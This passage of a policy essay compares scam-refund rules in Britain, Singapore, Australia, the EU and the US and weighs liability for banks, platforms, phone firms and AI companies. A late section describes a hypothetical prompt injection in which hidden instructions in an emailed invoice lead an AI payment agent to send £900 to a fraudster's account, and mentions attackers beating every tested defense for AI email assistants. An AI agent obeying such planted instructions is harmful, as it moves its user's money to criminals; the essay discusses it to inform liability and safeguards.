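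A platform could also be held responsible because it profits from a scam ad, but profit is a poor measure of how much it should pay. In the larger leaked network, affiliate fees were about 11% of takings, so confiscating all of them would have repaid victims only about that share of their losses.

Banks are best placed to compensate victims because they have the payment records, a complaints process and the money, whereas a domain registrar may be a tiny company in another country. This is a good reason for banks to pay first, but it doesn't show that they should bear the whole loss.

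### Payment by fault in Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024. It covers banks, certain other payment firms and mobile network operators, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024). Each has specific duties and must pay the victim if it breaches them.

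Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, describes the order of payment as a "waterfall". The bank pays if it breached one of its duties. If it met them all, the phone company pays if it breached one of its own, such as filtering scam texts. If both met their duties, the victim gets nothing under the framework. Banks come first because they hold customers' money and control whether it leaves.

A list of duties makes disputes easier to settle, since an investigator can check whether a filter was running. But a bank that has done everything on the list gains nothing under the framework by adding a cheap new precaution. Britain's refund rule avoids this problem because banks usually pay even if they followed every procedure.

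The framework also covers only a small part of fraud. It applies to unauthorized payments after a scammer impersonates a legitimate organization, so it excludes Ruth's payment. Deloitte notes that it also excludes scams that use malware. The framework does not make AI developers or online platforms share the losses, although 89% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms. Meta's three platforms accounted for 34.1% of cases, according to the Singapore Police Force. Separate codes in Singapore do require large platforms to act against scams.

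Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is broader, covering banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Their designation became law on May 22, 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The platforms covered are social media, search engines and messaging services, as the Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025) had proposed. AI development is not a listed sector, though an AI company that runs a search engine or social network could be covered for that service.

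The framework's six principles cover governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting. Three of them require companies to take "reasonable steps", according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. This standard can adapt to changing scams more easily than a fixed list can, but it is less predictable, so each industry will have a code with more specific requirements. The government published draft codes in May 2026 and was still developing them later in the year.

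Most duties under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework begin on March 31, 2027, and others should follow by the end of that year, according to the financial regulator ASIC's page on the framework. Companies can then face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, and victims can sue for damages. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a proposal to refund verified losses under A$3,000 automatically, without a full investigation.

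The automatic refund makes sense because finding out which of several companies was at fault can cost more than a small loss. The average British APP payment in 2025 was about £1,110, and a few hours of work at a bank, a platform and a phone company could cost much of that. Someone with a larger loss would need an investigation, but could take a complaint about any of the three industries to the same body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. That should help people like the former police officer from Belfast, whose bank and payment company each referred him elsewhere.

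### Europe's rules for banks and platforms

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is close to becoming law. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

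The text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires a bank to refund a consumer in full if a scammer posed as that bank through what looked like its own phone number, texts or email. The consumer must promptly tell the bank and the police. The bank can refuse if the consumer committed fraud or was grossly negligent, but it has to prove this.

The bank can sometimes recover the refund from the web host or platform that hosted the fraudulent content. Suppose a bank reports a fake login page at noon on Monday and the host ignores the report. On Tuesday, a scammer uses the page to steal €5,000 from another customer. The bank refunds the customer, and the host has to repay the bank. If the customer had lost the money on Monday morning, before the host had any sign that the page was fraudulent, the bank would bear the loss.

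This gives hosts a good reason to act on reports, but many phishing pages do most of their damage within hours. A host can also be liable without a report if a careful company would have recognized the fraud from facts the host already had, but it has no general duty to look for such facts.

René Repasi, who led the Parliament's work on the regulation, called the platform provision "a win for the Parliament" in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Negotiators discussed wider liability for large technology companies but dropped it, according to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026). The provision is fairly narrow, because platforms have to repay banks only for refunds of unauthorized payments and bank impersonation scams. Alder Trade never pretended to be Ruth's bank, so the provision would give Meta no new liability for showing her the ad.

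Two other provisions are more useful against Alder Trade. Very large platforms and search engines will have to refuse ads for regulated financial services unless the advertiser provides a license or registration number, or similar proof. They will also have to make their best efforts to check that this information is reliable, if automated tools can do so at a proportionate cost. Alder Trade could copy a real firm's number, so a platform should also check that the advertiser works for that firm.

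The other provision requires both banks to check a payment for signs of fraud, and the victim's bank must refund her if it can't show that both did so. This could cover Ruth's $6,000. But if both banks ran the checks and let the payment through anyway, her bank would owe her nothing under this rule, so banks have only an indirect incentive to check well.

National authorities must be able to impose a maximum fine of at least 10% of annual turnover on banks for breaches such as missing refund deadlines. The European Commission will enforce the duties of the largest platforms and search engines. The regulation is less favorable to victims of unauthorized payments than the October court ruling, because it would let a bank withhold an immediate refund if the bank had good reason to suspect the victim of gross negligence. The bank would then have 15 business days to investigate and decide whether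 to refund the payment.

The regulation does not cover AI developers as such, but it will probably apply to parts of their business. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. If ChatGPT keeps that status, OpenAI will have to check the licenses of its financial advertisers, warn users about new scams and set up a dedicated way for banks to contact it. An AI site builder that also hosts its customers' pages would probably count as a host, and might have to repay banks if it ignored reports of fraud.

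Neither role makes an AI company pay when a scammer uses its model to write a message and sends it elsewhere. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about ChatGPT's classification to remain open until the Commission begins supervising it. European regulators have also suggested that financial resilience rules could apply to AI companies that banks depend on, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Those rules aim to keep banks' technology running, so they would not entitle scam victims to refunds.

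### Bills in the United States

In the United States, banks generally have to refund consumers for unauthorized electronic payments, but not for payments a scammer persuaded them to send. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects platforms from much of the liability for material that other people post.

On June 30, 2026, the House Financial Services Committee advanced a package of bills to give banks more flexibility to combat payment fraud. Members had argued over whether federal standards should replace state ones, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). More freedom to delay a suspicious payment could protect someone like Ruth. But a bank that bears none of her loss has little financial reason to use that freedom, especially if a delay annoys her.

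Other bills have gone further. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which Democrats introduced in 2024, would have given refund rights to people deceived into paying and split the cost between the sender's and recipient's banks. It expired when that Congress ended. The AI LEAD Act, which a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. A scam victim would still have to show that a defect in the model caused the loss.

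The table compares the three frameworks outside the United States.

| | Singapore | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Banks, certain payment firms, mobile networks | Banks, phone companies, social media, search engines, messaging services | Banks and payment firms, phone and email providers, hosts, large platforms and search engines |
| Main duties | Specific precautions against phishing | Reasonable steps against scams; detailed codes still in draft | Refund bank impersonation scams; monitor payments; remove known fraud; check financial advertisers |
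| Penalty | Paying the victim's loss | Up to A$50 million per breach, plus damages | Refunds, repayment to banks, and fines |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since December 2024 | Most duties begin March 31, 2027 | Final vote due December 14; probably applies from late 2028 |
| AI developers | Not covered | Not a listed sector | Not as developers, but ChatGPT counts as a search engine |

### The companies' arguments and the victims'

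Banks can fairly object that they are the last to see a scam. If they alone pay for it, platforms have no financial reason to reject the ad that started it. Martin reports in *ABA backs tough new scam rules targeting banks and big tech* that the Australian Banking Association welcomed the draft plans to cover phone companies and platforms as well. The banks' objection is a good argument for making platforms contribute, but not for exempting banks, since Britain's refund rule seems to have pushed receiving banks to look harder for mule accounts.

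Platforms carry far more material than their staff can read. If they had to pay for every scam they missed, they would probably turn away many small, honest businesses. That is a reasonable objection to making them pay for scams in ordinary posts and private messages. It is much weaker for investment ads, which platforms review, accept payment for and deliver to people they select. A platform can check an advertiser's license without reading anyone's private messages, and Meta's own cost estimates suggest that the company could afford much broader checks.

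Phone companies usually have no lawful way to listen to what a caller says, and a scammer can move the conversation to an app the companies don't control, so it would be unfair to make them pay for every fraud committed over the phone. But they can filter texts and block calls from abroad that display domestic numbers. It would be better to make them pay when they breach specific duties, as Singapore does, than to give them a general duty to refund victims.

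AI companies have a similar defense, because a request to translate a friendly message rarely shows that the sender is a scammer. If they were liable for every fraudulent message, they would probably refuse more requests from honest users. The defense is much less convincing when a group of related accounts forges passports and records how much each victim has paid, or when the company itself hosts a fake website.

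Consumer groups tend to favor refunds that don't depend on proving fault. A victim can't inspect a platform's ad reviews or a bank's fraud alerts, so a right to a refund may be of little use to her if it requires that evidence. The British results so far show little sign of the carelessness that critics say refunds cause. A better objection is that a refund leaves the scammer with the money, so the cost should fall on companies that can prevent the next scam rather than on a public fund.

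A fair rule could require Ruth's bank to refund her first and let it recover half from the receiving bank, as in Britain. If the platform had run Alder Trade's ad without checking for a license, the rule could then make it repay both banks. Ruth would not have to prove which company had failed, and the platform would have a reason to check licenses. The rule would still need a simple way to settle small claims, such as fixed shares, because companies could otherwise spend more on arguing than the victim lost.

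### Liability for AI companies

Heiding and Lermen argue that AI companies' voluntary efforts to find and stop scammers are inconsistent and unenforced. They suggest making this monitoring mandatory, with possible civil liability for losses caused by inadequate safety measures. Companies would then have a stronger reason to invest in prevention, and victims could sue them rather than only an anonymous scammer overseas.

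The monitoring requirement is the stronger part of this proposal. AI companies find their best evidence of fraud by comparing conversations and accounts, and a company that isn't required to look can save money by not looking. Monitoring reduces privacy for honest users, especially business customers who now pay for services that keep no record of their conversations. A law could limit this loss of privacy by requiring investigations after certain warning signs, such as a report from a bank, instead of requiring staff to review every conversation.

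Civil liability would be harder to apply. Ruth would need to find out which company's model made the presenter's video, then show that the company's safeguards were inadequate and that better ones would have prevented her loss. A watermark might identify the company, but it wouldn't show whether the scam would have worked without the video. In the earlier example, one-third of Alder Trade's takings depended on the video. If a court divided losses that way, the AI company would owe Ruth $2,000 of her $6,000. A company that had to repay everything would have an incentive to prevent three times as much harm as its model caused.

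The more serious objection is that scammers can use open-weight models, where the developer can't monitor or ban them. Strict liability for hosted models could therefore move fraud to open-weight ones without reducing the total much, at least in text conversations, where scammers would lose little by switching.

A monitoring duty could still cover some use of open-weight models, because many people rent access to them instead of running them on their own computers. The duty could apply to any company that runs a model for customers, whoever developed it. A scammer with enough computing power could avoid such companies, but this would take more work and might produce lower-quality fake video.

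Governments could go further and make developers pay for fraud committed with downloaded copies of their models. That would probably discourage open releases in countries that enforced it, while leaving existing copies and foreign models available. This liability is hard to justify for fraud, because scammers mainly need models to write fluently, and honest users need that too.

Heiding and Lermen also recommend identity checks for people who buy domains and optional digital identities that let recipients verify who sent a message. Both would work whichever model the scammer used, so they partly address the objection about open-weight models.

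For now, it looks more practical for regulators to fine companies that fail to monitor for fraud than for each victim to sue. A regulator can examine how a company handles reports across thousands of accounts, and it doesn't have to prove what caused any one person to pay. Lawsuits make more sense when the company's failure is more closely connected to the victim's loss, for example if it kept hosting a fake bank page after the bank reported it.

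### An AI agent pays a false invoice

AI can also be the target of the deception. RUSI gives the hypothetical example of a very small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. This technique, *prompt injection*, places instructions in material that a model reads as part of its task. The business owner has not seen the instructions, clicked a link or approved the payment.

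Suppose the invoice is for £900. British law offers two routes to a refund, and the payment doesn't clearly fit either of them.

- If the payment was unauthorized, the bank should normally refund all £900 promptly. But under British law, a customer can consent to payments in advance, without approving each one. The bank can argue that the owner did so by letting the agent pay invoices.
- If the payment was APP fraud, the business is small enough to qualify, and it would get back at least £800 after the maximum deduction. But the rules define APP fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading a *consumer* to send money. They don't explain what happens when the fraudster deceives only software.

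The bank could therefore refuse a refund under one route because the payment was authorized, and under the other because there was too little human involvement, so the business would bear the loss. Much depends on what the owner agreed to. Permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay, and RUSI notes that the rules don't specify which kind a customer grants by setting up an agent.

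A sensible default would limit consent to accounts the owner has approved. Under that rule, the £900 payment would be unauthorized and the bank would refund it. Owners who wanted the agent to choose new suppliers could grant that power separately, perhaps with a lower spending limit.

The company that provides the agent can probably prevent this fraud most cheaply. It could hold any payment to changed bank details until the owner confirms them by calling the supplier on a known number. If the call takes five minutes, it is worth making to protect £900. The control shouldn't depend on the model detecting the hidden text. Heiding and Lermen cite a public challenge in which attackers eventually got past every defense tested for AI email assistants.

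The case for making an AI company pay is also much stronger here than when a scammer uses its chatbot. The business is the AI company's own customer, and the tool it bought to make payments failed at that task. The AI company had the invoice and the instruction to change the bank details, so it has little basis for claiming that it lacked context.

The EU's new regulation could serve as a model. It covers firms that start payments from a customer's bank account, and forbids them to change the payee or the amount. If such a firm is responsible for an unauthorized payment, the bank refunds the customer and the firm must repay the bank. An agent's provider might fall under this rule if it starts payments in this way. The regulation also treats a payment as unauthorized if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent. The business could argue that the fraudster modified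 this payment, while the bank could reply that the agent started it with permission and merely relied on false information.

These gaps will matter more if agents begin to handle much of people's shopping. At the British retailer John Lewis, AI agents accounted for 2.5% of searches in 2026, up from 0.3% a year earlier. That share is still small and covers searches rather than payments, so governments have some time to clarify the rules.

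### Misuse with fewer checkpoints

Most scams have to get past several companies before the victim loses money, and someone can often repay the loss. Other kinds of AI misuse lack one or both of these features. A person who used a model to help make a biological weapon would not need an ad, a website or a payment from the victim. Suppliers of biological materials might still stop the attack, but there would be fewer chances to do so after the model had helped than there are with a scam, and repayment could not undo any deaths.

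Models should therefore refuse more readily there, even if this frustrates honest researchers. By the earlier rule of thumb, if one misuse would cause $10 billion of harm and refusing an honest user costs $100, refusal is worthwhile when more than about one requester in 100 million would cause that harm. In fraud, losses are far smaller and banks can still stop the payment, so the same caution would make little sense.

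Partial protection is also less useful when a single success is catastrophic. A defense that stops 90% of scams prevents a great deal of harm, even though thousands get through. But if 20 people try to cause a disaster and each has an independent 10% chance of getting past the only defense, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. Adding a second, independent defense that also stops 90% of attempts reduces that chance to about 18%. Real attackers could learn from one another, so the second defense might help less than this.

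Liability gives a company less incentive to prevent harm that would cost more than everything the company owns. A bank can pay thousands of small refunds and learn from them, whereas an AI company might go bankrupt after one disaster and leave most victims unpaid. Governments therefore have a stronger case for requiring safety tests and access limits before any harm occurs.

Refusing a request for help with fraud or a biological weapon may prevent little if an equally capable open-weight model would answer it, however severe the potential harm. But filtering training data could be more useful against biological weapons than against fraud, because a model needs some specialized knowledge to help with a weapon.

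Cyberattacks fall between these examples. A ransomware gang has to collect a payment, so banks and cryptocurrency exchanges may be able to disrupt its business much as they disrupt scams. An attacker who only wants to shut down a hospital's computers doesn't need to be paid, so those defenses offer little protection.
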